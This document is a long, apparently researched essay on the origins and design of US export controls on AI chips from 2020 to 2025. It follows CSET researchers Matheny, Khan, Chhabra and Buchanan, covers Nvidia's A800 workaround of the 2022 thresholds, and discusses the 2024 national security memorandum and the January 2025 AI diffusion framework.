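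The search for ten more cases seems to have found about one. The closest was the later work on biology, which extended to biology equipment. Buchanan gave no details of it, and it probably happened after Matheny had left. The idea fits what Matheny told Hammond-Errey in 2023. He said that machines that read and write DNA contain parts that few companies make, and that some quantum devices depend on a small number of niobium foundries. But he thought no other industry was as concentrated as semiconductors.

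### Was competition a cover for his worries about risk?

One possible reading is that Matheny cared about catastrophe and learned to talk about China because officials would listen. He had told effective altruists to go into government before he went to the White House himself. His language shifted towards competition once he was at CSET and on the commission. And someone worried about who could train dangerous models might want to restrict computing power.

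He hid little, which counts against this theory. He published the extinction paper under his own name and discussed Bostrom's ideas with a journalist while running an intelligence agency. While directing CSET and serving on the commission, he gave a public lecture at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which advertised the subject as AI and American national security. Anyone in the Biden team who looked him up would have known what worried him. He did emphasise different things to different audiences, as nearly everyone who testifies to Congress does.

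The policy itself doesn't look much like a disguised safety measure either. American companies were closest to building the most capable models, so a rule meant to reduce the danger from such models would have had to cover those companies. The October 2022 controls restricted China instead. A safety motive could still have played a part, because someone might want an American lead to allow more time for safety work. But competition already justified the policy, so this motive would only have been a further reason to support it and would not have shown in the text of the rule.

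A better explanation is that Matheny held both concerns openly and acted on the one for which the government had a tool. Export law already let the Commerce Department control sales to China, and CSET had worked out which equipment mattered. The White House of 2021 had no tested equivalent for an AI accident at an American company. This also explains the later work on biology equipment, which applied the method used for chips to Matheny's oldest concern.

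Matheny seems to have separated the two concerns less sharply than even this explanation does. In 2023 he told Schneider that a crash program to make AI more capable could do more harm than good if it came before a deep foundation in safety and security. Someone who simply wanted to beat China would be unlikely to say that. But he also asked for export controls, which would be unlikely if he thought the race was a distraction. His White House memos from 2021 and 2022 could still change this assessment, particularly if he used them to defend the chip controls on safety grounds that the administration kept out of its public case.

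## How Georgetown researchers' chip proposals became the October 2022 export controls

The chip proposals that CSET's researchers published in 2020, before they joined the Biden administration, overlap a good deal with what the government did in 2022, with one big difference. Saif Khan, who wrote the most detailed proposals, wanted America and its allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking machines but keep selling it advanced chips. The White House he later joined cut off China's access to the best AI chips before America's allies had agreed to withhold the machines.

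### Withhold the machines, sell the chips

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) began with the economics of chip factories. Smaller transistors make chips faster and cheaper to run, but a factory that could make the smallest ones cost more than $10 billion, and equipment could account for 80 percent of that. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominated the equipment market, and China produced only about 2 percent. China was spending heavily to catch up, and subsidies to SMIC, its leading chipmaker, came to more than 40 percent of the company's revenue, compared with 3 percent or less for its main foreign rivals. But SMIC still needed foreign equipment, and the American, Dutch and Japanese governments could block its sale.

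Those governments already required licenses for lithography machines that could print transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn wanted the governments to deny these licenses by default, and to do the same for other kinds of equipment that their countries and allies dominated. The machines already in China would gradually wear out. By Khan and Flynn's estimate, China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.2 percent if advanced capacity counts for more. The estimate assumes that China would lose all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below, so it shows the effect the controls would have if they succeeded, but not whether they would succeed.

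The Georgetown researchers wanted democracies to keep exporting chips to China for peaceful commercial use, and to deny them only to its military and surveillance agencies. They reasoned that if Chinese companies couldn't buy foreign chips, they would buy from Chinese factories and give those factories the customers they needed to grow. And as long as China had to buy its best chips abroad, the sellers could set conditions on how it used them.

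In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) turned the plan into a decision tree. Governments should start by restricting the equipment, materials and software that advanced factories need. If that failed, they could try to slow China's chip designers. If it worked, China would still depend on imports, and governments could restrict chips for particular uses and users. Two months before the national security commission, Khan named the same two types of lithography machine and proposed the same presumption against granting licenses. The commission could have taken this from CSET, or both could have taken it from the same conversations, since Matheny belonged to both, so we can't tell from a match with the 2022 rule which institution deserves the credit.

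Khan's list of options also included controls on chips that foreign factories made with American equipment or software, and on access to cloud computing, so he had considered something very like the legal route the administration took. But he advised governments to "broadly permit" chip exports for peaceful uses, and to avoid acting alone where China could find another supplier. He also suggested offering to relax export controls in negotiations over China's subsidies. Sullivan later told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

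Ben Buchanan approached the subject from AI rather than chip manufacturing. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he complained that policymakers treated compute as a "boring commodity", though AI systems need trillions or quadrillions of calculations to learn. He called advanced compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations". If he is right, there is a reason to control the chips themselves, because a country needs them to build AI now. Equipment controls work more slowly, since they affect the chips that China will be able to make in five or ten years.

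Tarun Chhabra, who focused on alliances, co-wrote the paper on allied coordination that Matheny cited to Congress in 2020. The Wire China also lists him, Buchanan and Khan as co-authors of reports that urged America and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Khan's plan couldn't work without allied coordination, because if the Dutch kept selling lithography machines, a US ban on exporting American equipment would mostly hurt American companies.

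All this work is about competition with China, with some concern for human rights. Khan did write that control over chip production would help democracies ensure that AI and other technologies were developed "safely and ethically". But the dangers he described came from what the Chinese state might do with the technology, such as starting arms races or improving its surveillance, rather than from a model escaping its makers' control.

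### From the transition to 7 October 2022

The future officials started work on equipment during the presidential transition, as Khan's papers recommended. Sullivan then created an NSC directorate for technology and national security, where Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan all worked. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he recalled having staff whose job was to press him about long-term projects, including the chip controls, while he dealt with wars and other emergencies.

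Chhabra had to get the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree, and former officials mostly praise him for doing so. He had no new law to work with. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the team took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The official also said Chhabra knew what he wanted to do from the day he arrived. The official's account is more persuasive than Buchanan's praise because Commerce often wanted looser controls than the White House did, though the official spoke anonymously.

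The departments were slow to move. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in one meeting someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and pointed out that the people in the room dealt with practice. He thinks some of the delay was fair, because the government was about to stop one of America's most valuable companies from selling its best products to a country of more than a billion people.

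At some point the team extended the plan to AI chips and decided to enforce it abroad with the foreign direct product rule. The Wire China doesn't credit any one official with these changes. They had probably been made by the end of 2021. Two people told the magazine that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party that year why the government wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, and a plan to control only American-made equipment would hardly have prompted that question. The United States used the rule against Russia two months later, after the invasion of Ukraine.

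Biden approved the controls in early 2022 but wanted them narrow. Former officials remember him talking about scalpels and surgery. He was more aggressive about competition with China in general, telling his team to "go for the jugular". Talks with the Dutch and the Japanese dragged on through the spring and summer, while Nvidia prepared to start full production of the H100, a much more powerful successor to its A100. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

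In August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile tests and large military exercises. One former official said this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, which were already well under way. That month the government privately told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the A100 or the H100 to China, so the policy on AI chips took effect for at least the most important company several weeks before the rule came out.

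Sullivan gave his speech about keeping the largest possible lead on 16 September. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra explained the decision to abandon the two-generation goal. He said America and its allies didn't aim to keep the Soviet Union two generations behind during the Cold War. That idea became popular after the Soviet collapse, when America had no major enemy, and he thought it made little sense against a country preparing to fight American troops. The host, Jordan Schneider, introduced the line from the speech by reminding Chhabra that he used to be a speechwriter. Chhabra explained the reasoning behind it but didn't claim to have written it.

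On 7 October the Commerce Department published the rule, which surprised analysts. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that he hadn't expected America to stop selling AI chips to China at all. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce bureau responsible, called the decision to act alone a "down payment" to show the allies that America was willing to bear some of the cost. By the end of January 2023 the Dutch and the Japanese had agreed to follow, though with weaker controls.

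The rule came two months after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chipmaking in America. The Atlantic Council's *US China Semiconductor Standoff* (2023) treats the two measures as parts of one turn towards competition with China. Khan had paired subsidies with export controls in 2021, calling them "promote" and "protect" policies. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Khan and Chhabra deserved tremendous credit for their work on the act and that he himself deserved none. This is the most specific credit any former colleague gives Khan for his work in government. On the export rule, they mostly mention him as one of the group. But the commission had also asked for subsidies, and Congress wrote the law, so Khan's paper was one source among several.

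### The wrong way round?

Khan's decision tree put allied controls on equipment first and narrow limits on chips later. The administration instead imposed a broad ban on the best chips at once and accepted slower equipment controls with more gaps. It used the foreign direct product rule for chips but negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese about machines. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that negotiating let China buy more machines than it otherwise could have. He defends the choice because he thinks coercing friends does long-term harm, though he admits he can't prove it. This part of the policy most resembles Chhabra's earlier work on alliances at CSET, but a Democratic national security adviser would probably have valued allies without a think tank's advice.

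According to Schneider, exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls and then doubled again. Some of this was stockpiling, and much of the equipment may have been for older types of chip. But the result is close to what Khan and Flynn had warned about. Chinese companies couldn't buy the best foreign chips, so they had a strong reason to buy Chinese ones, and Chinese factories could still import many of the machines needed to make them.

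By 2025 Chhabra did not believe the theory behind the warning, and he may never have. He told ChinaTalk that China had been determined to replace American technology since the first Trump administration acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei. He challenged anyone to name an industry in which keeping China "addicted" to American products had worked. He said China typically bought a product until it could make its own, then pushed out the American seller. On this view, America gains nothing lasting by selling chips, so it may as well use the years before China catches up to build a lead.

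Chhabra is probably right about what China intended. Khan and Flynn themselves reported that the Communist Party wanted independence in chips by 2030 and planned to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years, while Chinese companies could still buy almost anything they wanted. But their argument was about customers. Even a determined government can struggle to build a domestic chip industry if its own technology companies prefer to buy from Nvidia. Chhabra's reply doesn't address this. In the administration's defense, it cared more about the next few years of AI than about the Chinese chip industry of the 2030s, and over those few years a ban on chips does much more than a ban on chipmaking machines.

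### Nvidia's A800

The weakest point of the 2022 rule was that a chip like Nvidia's needed a license only if it reached two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one for how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

The calculation score multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. According to Nvidia's published figures, the A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. It could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the data-transfer threshold. Because it reached both thresholds, it needed a license, which the government would presumably refuse.

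Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated at the same speed, but Nvidia had cut its data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second.

| | A100 | A800 | Threshold in 2022 | Threshold in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Data transfer (gigabytes a second) | 600 | 400 | 600 | None |
| License needed in 2022? | Yes | No | | |
| License needed in 2023? | Yes | Yes | | |

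The drafters had a sensible reason to think a threshold for data transfer would restrict chips for AI and spare chips for games. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly send each other results, so slow connections make a chip less useful for training but don't affect somebody playing a video game on a single chip. But the A800 still has all the computing power of an A100, and good engineers can arrange the work so that the chips need to communicate less. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the criterion "didn't make sense".

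In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the data-transfer threshold. The A800's score of 4,992 was now enough by itself to put the chip under the controls, and the same change restricted the H800, Nvidia's slowed-down version of the H100. The department also extended the rules to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

The revision added a measure called performance density, the calculation score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This blocks another way around the rule, which is to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, well under 4,800, and a customer could have bought twice as many. But the A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04, and a chip with half the score and half the area has the same density. Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a density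 of at least 5.92 faces the strictest controls if its score is at least 1,600, so the half-sized chip would need a license too.

Buchanan wishes the team had used performance density as a measure in 2022. It would have made the rule more robust, but it wouldn't have stopped the A800 if the drafters had also kept the data-transfer condition. Their mistake was to restrict only chips that met both thresholds.

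For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips that did the same calculations as the ones America had banned. It's hard to say how much this mattered. According to The Wire China, Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of its total revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent. These figures also cover other products and a longer period, but they suggest that the first version of the rule cost Nvidia less than it had feared and held China back less than the White House had hoped.

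### Whether AGI was a motive

Explaining why he wanted the chip controls, Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the policy made sense without any assumptions about AGI. But he also said that a 2020 paper on scaling laws and the release that year of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, convinced him and others that compute was important. The paper, by Dario Amodei and other researchers who later founded Anthropic, gave mathematical support to the idea that AI systems improve predictably as their developers use more compute.

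These claims are compatible. A scaling law describes how much a model improves with each increase in compute, but not whether or when the improvement will lead to a machine that can do all human work. Someone could look at GPT-3 and conclude that the country with the most chips would have the best AI for spying and hacking, without having an opinion on AGI. That fits Buchanan's article from the summer of 2020, which is about leverage between countries.

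The government's public case for the controls was about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and had little to do with language models. Chhabra accepts that the case was true, but he told ChinaTalk that language models were "a big focus" in 2022, and that officials talked about nuclear modelling because people could understand it most easily. He said nuclear modelling didn't use chips on a scale that export controls would really affect. Schneider guessed that it might account for 1 or 2 percent of the chips, or less.

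Chhabra's job at Anthropic gives him some reason to remember the policy this way, but the rule's scoring formula supports his account. Scientists who simulate nuclear weapons mostly need very precise calculations on 64-bit numbers, while AI developers can use 16 bits or fewer. The A100 scores 4,992 only because it is so fast at low-precision calculations. On 64-bit numbers it performs at most about 19.5 trillion operations a second, which would give it a score of about 1,250, well below the threshold. If the drafters had cared mainly about nuclear modelling, they would have had little reason to count 8-bit operations. The rule also covered supercomputers in a separate provision. So it looks as if the chip threshold was meant for AI and the supercomputer provision for the uses that officials talked about in public.

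Sullivan's accounts are harder to reconcile. He told The Wire China that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to it. In a 2025 interview on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the original reason more modestly, saying that America shouldn't give a serious competitor something it could use to gain a military advantage, whether in a weapons system or in very powerful AI. He then said that language models changed the calculation and made officials "think differently about what exactly is inside the yard", meaning the small set of technologies they wanted to restrict. In that account, language models seem to have become a focus later, while Chhabra remembers them as one from the start.

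Chhabra and Sullivan were most likely paying attention to different things in 2022. Chhabra and his directors had read the research on language models and wrote the policy with it in mind. Sullivan had Ukraine and much else to deal with, and he seems to have accepted the broader point that AI mattered and needed chips. He told The Cognitive Revolution that demonstrations of language models early in his time in office made an impression on him, but also that he thinks in "quite linear and concrete terms" and has trouble with ideas like AI that improves itself. He could easily have approved the policy for less speculative reasons than those of the staff who designed it.

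The best evidence that AGI came up is a planning exercise from 2022. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, Sullivan brought several agencies together to work through how an AI race with China might go. The scenarios ranged from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI. The results are classified. The exercise shows that senior officials took the possibility seriously enough to plan for it in the year of the chip controls, which was unusual at the time, but it doesn't show that they expected it to happen, since governments also plan for events they consider unlikely.

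The controls probably didn't come from the exercise, either. Sullivan told The Verge that the scenarios assumed "continuity of the export control policy" and that nobody had considered what would happen if America rolled it back. The participants apparently took the controls as given and asked what else might happen, rather than whether to impose them. The records could show otherwise if they are ever released, particularly if the exercise took place before Biden approved the controls early that year.

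The prospect of AGI may have affected how far officials were willing to go. Most of the banned chips would have gone to ordinary businesses, and the policy was bound to annoy allies and hurt American companies. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that officials have to weigh this damage against the advantage they expect from a technology, and should take more risk if they think it could be "transformative". An official who expected modest progress in AI might have supported Khan's original plan and stopped there, while one who saw even a small chance of AGI within a decade would be more willing to ban the chips outright. None of the officials has said publicly how likely he thought AGI was at the time, so it isn't possible to tell how much this influenced them.

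There is much less evidence of concern about frontier risk. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, which he published after leaving office, Sullivan warns of a powerful AI system with aims its makers didn't intend and says he wants the two countries to discuss that danger. The officials who describe the 2021 and 2022 meetings talk about keeping a lead over China and don't mention preventing an accident. Matheny may have been an exception.

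### What would have happened without them

The first Trump administration had already tried most of the tools. In 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars companies from selling American technology to a listed firm without a license. This didn't work very well. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that suppliers argued their goods weren't American exports because they hadn't been shipped from the United States. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, called the administration's approach to a complicated supply chain "clumsy" and noted that even chips designed by American companies are often made abroad. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop the Taiwanese company TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also blacklisted SMIC and pressured the Dutch.

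CSET got some of the ideas from the government. The Dutch had already decided not to renew a license to ship their most advanced machine to China when Khan and Flynn published their paper, and the two praised the decision as "a commendable start" to what they were proposing. Sullivan told The Wire China that Trump's officials had pioneered this kind of restriction and that Biden's took it forward, although he had political reasons to claim the idea for his own side.

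Other think tanks were making similar suggestions. In the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper, CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020) urged democracies to rethink their exports of advanced technology, with semiconductors as its main example. ITIF (2020), a technology and innovation think tank, wanted America to give up unilateral controls and work with other chipmaking countries. But in May 2020, CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm America more than China. The debate was already under way in Washington, and Sullivan and Biden could have found somebody else to write an equipment rule if CSET had never existed.

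This complicates the case for CSET's influence. Its papers match the equipment controls well, but some version of those controls would probably have happened anyway. The ban on AI chips probably wouldn't have happened when it did without the former CSET staff, but Khan advised against such a ban in his papers. Buchanan's article is better evidence of influence, but he wrote about why compute matters, and the published extract contains no plan for a ban. CSET therefore contributed to the chip half of the rule mostly through people who understood the subject and either changed their minds about what to do or had always been more hawkish than CSET's papers.

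Their clearest contribution was to the scope of the policy. Trump's officials had targeted particular companies, but a rule that names Huawei doesn't stop another Chinese company from buying the same chip and training the same model. The Biden rule applied to all of China and defined the banned chips by what they could do. Writing that definition required somebody who knew what makes a chip good for AI, and in early 2021 very few officials knew or cared. McGuire or someone at the Commerce Department might have proposed the same thing anyway. But Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell something like the A800 even in 2023, when ChatGPT was already well known, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". She did favor other parts of the 2023 revision, including its extension to Chinese companies abroad. Still, a rule written by her department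 alone in 2022 would probably have been looser on chips.

They also affected the timing. The rule came out about seven weeks before ChatGPT, and Buchanan is proud that the team acted before "the whole world woke up". Without them, the government might well have restricted AI chips in 2023 or 2024, once Congress and the newspapers were paying attention. By then Chinese companies could have bought large numbers of H100s, and Nvidia would have had more sales to defend and more time to lobby. But the flaw in the first rule reduced the benefit of acting early, because the same companies could buy the H800 until October 2023.

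Their record on technical design, where specialists should help most, is mixed. They picked a good target and a reasonable way to score performance, and the 4,800 threshold survived the revision. But they undid much of this with the condition on data transfer. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at Commerce under Biden, told The Wire China that the information kept changing and officials had to keep updating the rules. That's a fair defense of many of the later changes. It's less convincing for the A800, since a company that loses a large market because its chip transfers 600 gigabytes a second will obviously try to make one with a lower transfer rate.

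## Ben Buchanan and White House AI policy from 2023 to January 2025

Buchanan had worked at OSTP and was one of several specialists on the NSC staff when the chip rule, which governed what China could buy, came out. In June 2023 he became the White House special adviser on AI, a job that dealt mostly with the AI American companies were building and how the US government used AI.

### Working for the chief of staff

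The president's chief of staff oversees domestic as well as foreign policy, so people who work with his office can press almost any department. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he had more control there than before, and gave hiring as an example. An NSC director would have had little say over hiring at other agencies. In June 2024 he told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that agencies had hired hundreds of people with AI skills and would have thousands by the end of that year or the next. In late 2025 he put the total for 2023 and 2024 at probably more than a thousand, which is fewer than he had forecast.

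Large AI data centers need a great deal of electricity, and total American demand for it had barely grown for 25 years. In September 2024 the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, Sullivan and the head of the National Economic Council called in the leaders of AI companies, chip companies, data center builders and utilities. Many of the obstacles were state and local rules, which the White House couldn't change. But it could make federal agencies process permits faster, and Buchanan told CSIS that companies had noticed the difference.

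The new job also took him away from some of the China work. When Allen asked him at CSIS about smuggled chips and chips TSMC had made for Huawei, Buchanan said investigations of particular companies were firewalled from the chief of staff's office. He also hadn't worked on the December 2024 controls, which restricted the fast memory that AI chips need. He may have had less influence over export rules in 2024 than in 2022, even though he was more senior.

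Buchanan gained little legal power. He told the Washington AI Network that the government couldn't compel companies to tell the public what data they trained on or to label AI-generated images. The main exception was the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wartime. Executive Order 14110 used it to make companies hand over their safety test results, but didn't limit what they could build.

### Why the White House turned to frontier risk in 2023

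In 2022 the White House worried mainly about China's access to chips, but by the summer of 2023 it was also asking American companies to check whether their own models were dangerous. Biden and Vice President Harris had called in the heads of the AI companies in May 2023, the month before Buchanan's promotion, so his promotion can't have started this. In July the companies promised to have independent testers attack their systems before release, looking for security threats as well as bias, and to publish reports on each major system. Fifteen companies had signed up by the following June.

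Buchanan attributed the pressure for this to Biden, although he could have pushed for it himself from the NSC. He said on The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that his job existed because Biden insisted the government couldn't move at its usual pace on AI.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 best explains the timing of the White House's AI policy. Within months, people who had never followed AI were seeing it in the news. Biden saw a fake video of himself that he couldn't tell from a real one, which Buchanan called "a catalyzing thing". But fake videos have little to do with frontier risk, and public excitement about a chatbot could just as easily have led to a policy on jobs or copyright, with nothing on biological weapons.

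Buchanan told Klein that AI companies rarely lobbied him for particular policies, except to ask for more electricity. They mostly warned him that powerful AI was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. Some of their staff also told the White House that they knew little about biology, while the government had studied biological weapons for decades. He told ChinaTalk that this was one reason for creating the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department that tests models and writes guidance on testing.

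Some critics suspect that the companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Buchanan replied that the companies hadn't known the order would require them to hand over test results, and that some weren't pleased. That is plausible, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. His reply also doesn't apply to the promises of July 2023, which the White House worked out with the companies.

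A third explanation is that senior officials who came from neither CSET nor the commission wanted the change. Buchanan credits two of them, Sullivan and Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, with protecting the team's work "at every turn". He says he was promoted less for knowing about AI than for being able to explain it to people like them and the president. If this explanation is right, Reed mattered a lot, but Buchanan describes what Reed did for the team, not what Reed believed about dangerous models.

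Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that as national security adviser he met the leaders of all the frontier AI labs, as well as investors, academics and technologists who doubted the claims about AI. So he heard the warnings directly and didn't need a former CSET researcher to relay them.

The United States would very likely have turned to frontier AI risk in 2023 even without Buchanan. Britain did so that year with no group of former CSET staff in its government. It held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, and more than two dozen countries signed the summit's declaration. The G7 countries agreed that autumn on a code of conduct for AI developers, based heavily on the American companies' promises. Buchanan probably had more influence on how the US policy worked than on whether there was one.

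The older concern about China continued alongside the new one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials and concluded that technology was at the center of the administration's China strategy. It thanks Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire for their help, so its account comes partly from the people it describes. But the chip controls are strong evidence for the same conclusion. The administration tightened them in October 2023, the same month as the executive order.

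### The memorandum of October 2024

A national security memorandum is equivalent to an executive order for the agencies that deal with defense, intelligence and foreign policy. The 2023 order had called for one on AI, which was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

In June 2024 Buchanan said that the memorandum was due on 26 July and that his team couldn't miss the date, having met every deadline so far. Biden issued it on 24 October, which left his administration less than three months to carry it out. In December Buchanan told CSIS that everything the order required had been done on time. That could be true if the July deadline was for giving the president a draft.

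The full title of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three aims, of which the first is American leadership and only the last is about safety. Brainard (2024), in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, said that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security. The memorandum accordingly directed Buchanan to study the obstacles to building more data centers and power plants.

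The second aim is to use AI in national security work. Sullivan said America led in building the best models but was behind in using them. American satellites, for example, take far more pictures than human analysts can look at, and an AI system could pick out the important ones. This aim applies the concern about competition with China to America's own bureaucracy, since denying China chips does the Pentagon little good if it can't use the models that American companies make with such chips.

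The memorandum's safety provisions rely on cooperation. Companies can choose to share models with the AI Safety Institute for testing before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to do so by December 2024. The memorandum also supports common safety standards with other countries. A long passage sets out what the government will not do with AI. It is only partly about frontier risk, because much of the danger comes from the government misusing ordinary systems, for instance by using them to watch its own citizens.

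The government also offered to help AI companies protect their models from foreign spies, which serves both aims. If China stole a model, it would gain years of American work for almost nothing, and anyone with a copy of a model can usually remove its safeguards.

All of this assumes that AI will improve quickly. According to the White House fact sheet, the memorandum's "fundamental premise" is that advances at the frontier will matter for national security "in the near future". Buchanan pointed CSIS to a line about a paradigm shift "within AI". The Defense Department had used AI for decades, but mostly systems trained for one task, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph. The memorandum told officials that general-purpose models were a different technology and that experience with the older kind wasn't enough. It compared their importance to that of nuclear weapons and space. These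 claims are all compatible with AGI being decades away.

A speaker at the same CSIS event complained that the earlier Blueprint and the executive order seemed to come from a different administration than the memorandum. Buchanan answered that the same people had written all three, and that the documents would conflict only if safety slowed technology down. He likes to cite the railroads, which could run trains faster once they had better brakes and signals.

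The example works well for products that people are afraid to use. It's less helpful if a test shows that a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon and a Chinese competitor is six months behind. The company would then have to give up some of its lead or take the risk, and the memorandum didn't specify which. Klein also offered nuclear power as a counterexample. After a few frightening accidents, governments regulated it so heavily that, in its supporters' view, it never reached its potential.

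### A worldwide chip rule

At CSIS, Buchanan hinted at another rule, saying the government wanted to know where advanced chips were going, who was using them and probably how many there were. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and Russia remained cut off. Most other countries, including friendly ones such as Poland and Israel, faced a standard limit of about 50,000 of the best chips each through 2027, though approved companies could exceed it.

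The main aim was still to stay ahead of China. Chinese companies could get around the earlier rules by buying chips through third countries or renting data centers there, and limiting the number of chips makes both harder. The rule also gave American companies a reason to build their largest data centers at home or in allied countries. Klein asked Buchanan about the possibility that energy-rich Gulf states would otherwise end up hosting the most powerful models.

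The rule's most unusual part covered a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Chip controls accomplish much less if China can get the weights, so companies would need a license to send the weights of the most powerful models to most countries. This applied to "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

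The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Nvidia's H100 chip can do nearly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in training it might manage 40 percent of that. About 32,000 H100s would then need three months to do 10^26 operations. Very few companies had that many chips when the rule came out. But a country with its full allowance of 50,000 could have trained such a model in about two months. The limit on chips would therefore have let countries in the middle group build models of this size, but kept them from matching companies that were already putting 100,000 chips in one place.

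The export rule took its threshold of 10^26 operations from a safety policy, Executive Order 14110, which had used it to decide which developers must report their training and safety tests to the government. The threshold was originally meant to identify models that might be dangerous whoever used them, but the export rule used it to identify models that America didn't want others to have.

It is a crude measure for either purpose, because it counts the computing that went into a model, not what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model one year could miss equally dangerous ones the next. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that Buchanan told Klein showed strong progress in efficiency.

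Borrowing the number doesn't prove that the officials had a safety motive, since companies were already tracking it and it was the obvious one to use. The rule also left out "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Buchanan said that users can easily remove the safeguards from such models, so an official who cared mainly about misuse would have wanted to control them first. But the exemption has other explanations. American export law generally doesn't cover published information, and in July 2024 the administration had concluded that there wasn't yet enough evidence to restrict open weights.

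The table shows how the main provisions of the memorandum and the rule fit the three ideas. The classification is a matter of judgment, and the secondary aims are the most debatable part.

| Provision | Advantage over China | Frontier risk | Assumes rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum: more power for data centers | Main aim | No | Yes |
| Memorandum: frontier models in defense and intelligence | Main aim | No | Yes |
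| Memorandum: protecting AI companies from spies | Main aim | Secondary | Yes |
| Memorandum: voluntary safety tests | Secondary | Main aim | Yes |
| Memorandum: limits on the government's own uses | No | Partly | No |
| Chip rule: limits on chips by country | Main aim | Secondary | Yes |
| Chip rule: licenses for closed weights | Main aim | Secondary | Yes |

Nearly all of the White House's AI policy in this period assumes rapid progress, because neither the dangers nor the advantages of AI would justify so much effort if it were about to stop improving.

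### What Buchanan said about AGI, and when

Buchanan's belief in the importance of computing power has hardly changed since his 2020 article in Foreign Affairs, but his statements about AGI have changed a good deal. He avoided the subject while in office. When the Washington AI Network's host asked him in June 2024 about people who think AI will end the world, he said the White House wasn't trying to make the public more or less positive about the technology. In December he described the new general-purpose models to CSIS "without getting into the AGI discussion".

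Less than three months later, six weeks after leaving the White House, Buchanan told Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable systems in the next couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency". He dislikes the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. But a moment later he said he wasn't sure that the next four years would bring AGI in the usual sense, though he expected something like it. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* summarises his view more loosely as a prediction of transformative AI before the end of the decade.

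Buchanan probably didn't change his mind much in three months. He told Klein that the trend had looked very clear from inside the White House, and an official who speaks for the president can't casually predict that machines will do most people's jobs. But he also said the trend was clearer in 2025 than in 2023 and 2024, so he may have become more confident as well as freer to talk.

By late 2025 Buchanan thought AI progress was speeding up. He cited AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to do some of the mathematics used in training AI, which suggested that AI could help build better AI. But he also told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

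Buchanan's account of the purpose of America's AI lead has changed more than his forecasts have. He told CSIS that the chip controls were needed to keep American technology out of China's military, but he told Klein that the United States should ideally use its lead for safety and for coordination, possibly with China, instead of rushing ahead. He told ChinaTalk that the lead gave America time and was worth nothing if America wasted it, but his concern there was the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly. He compared this to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used more effectively.

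These purposes compete. The government can use a six-month lead to test models more carefully or to get them into military use sooner, but it would be hard to do both fully in the same six months. Buchanan may well believe in both purposes, which the memorandum also included, but he didn't say in these interviews which should take priority when they conflict.

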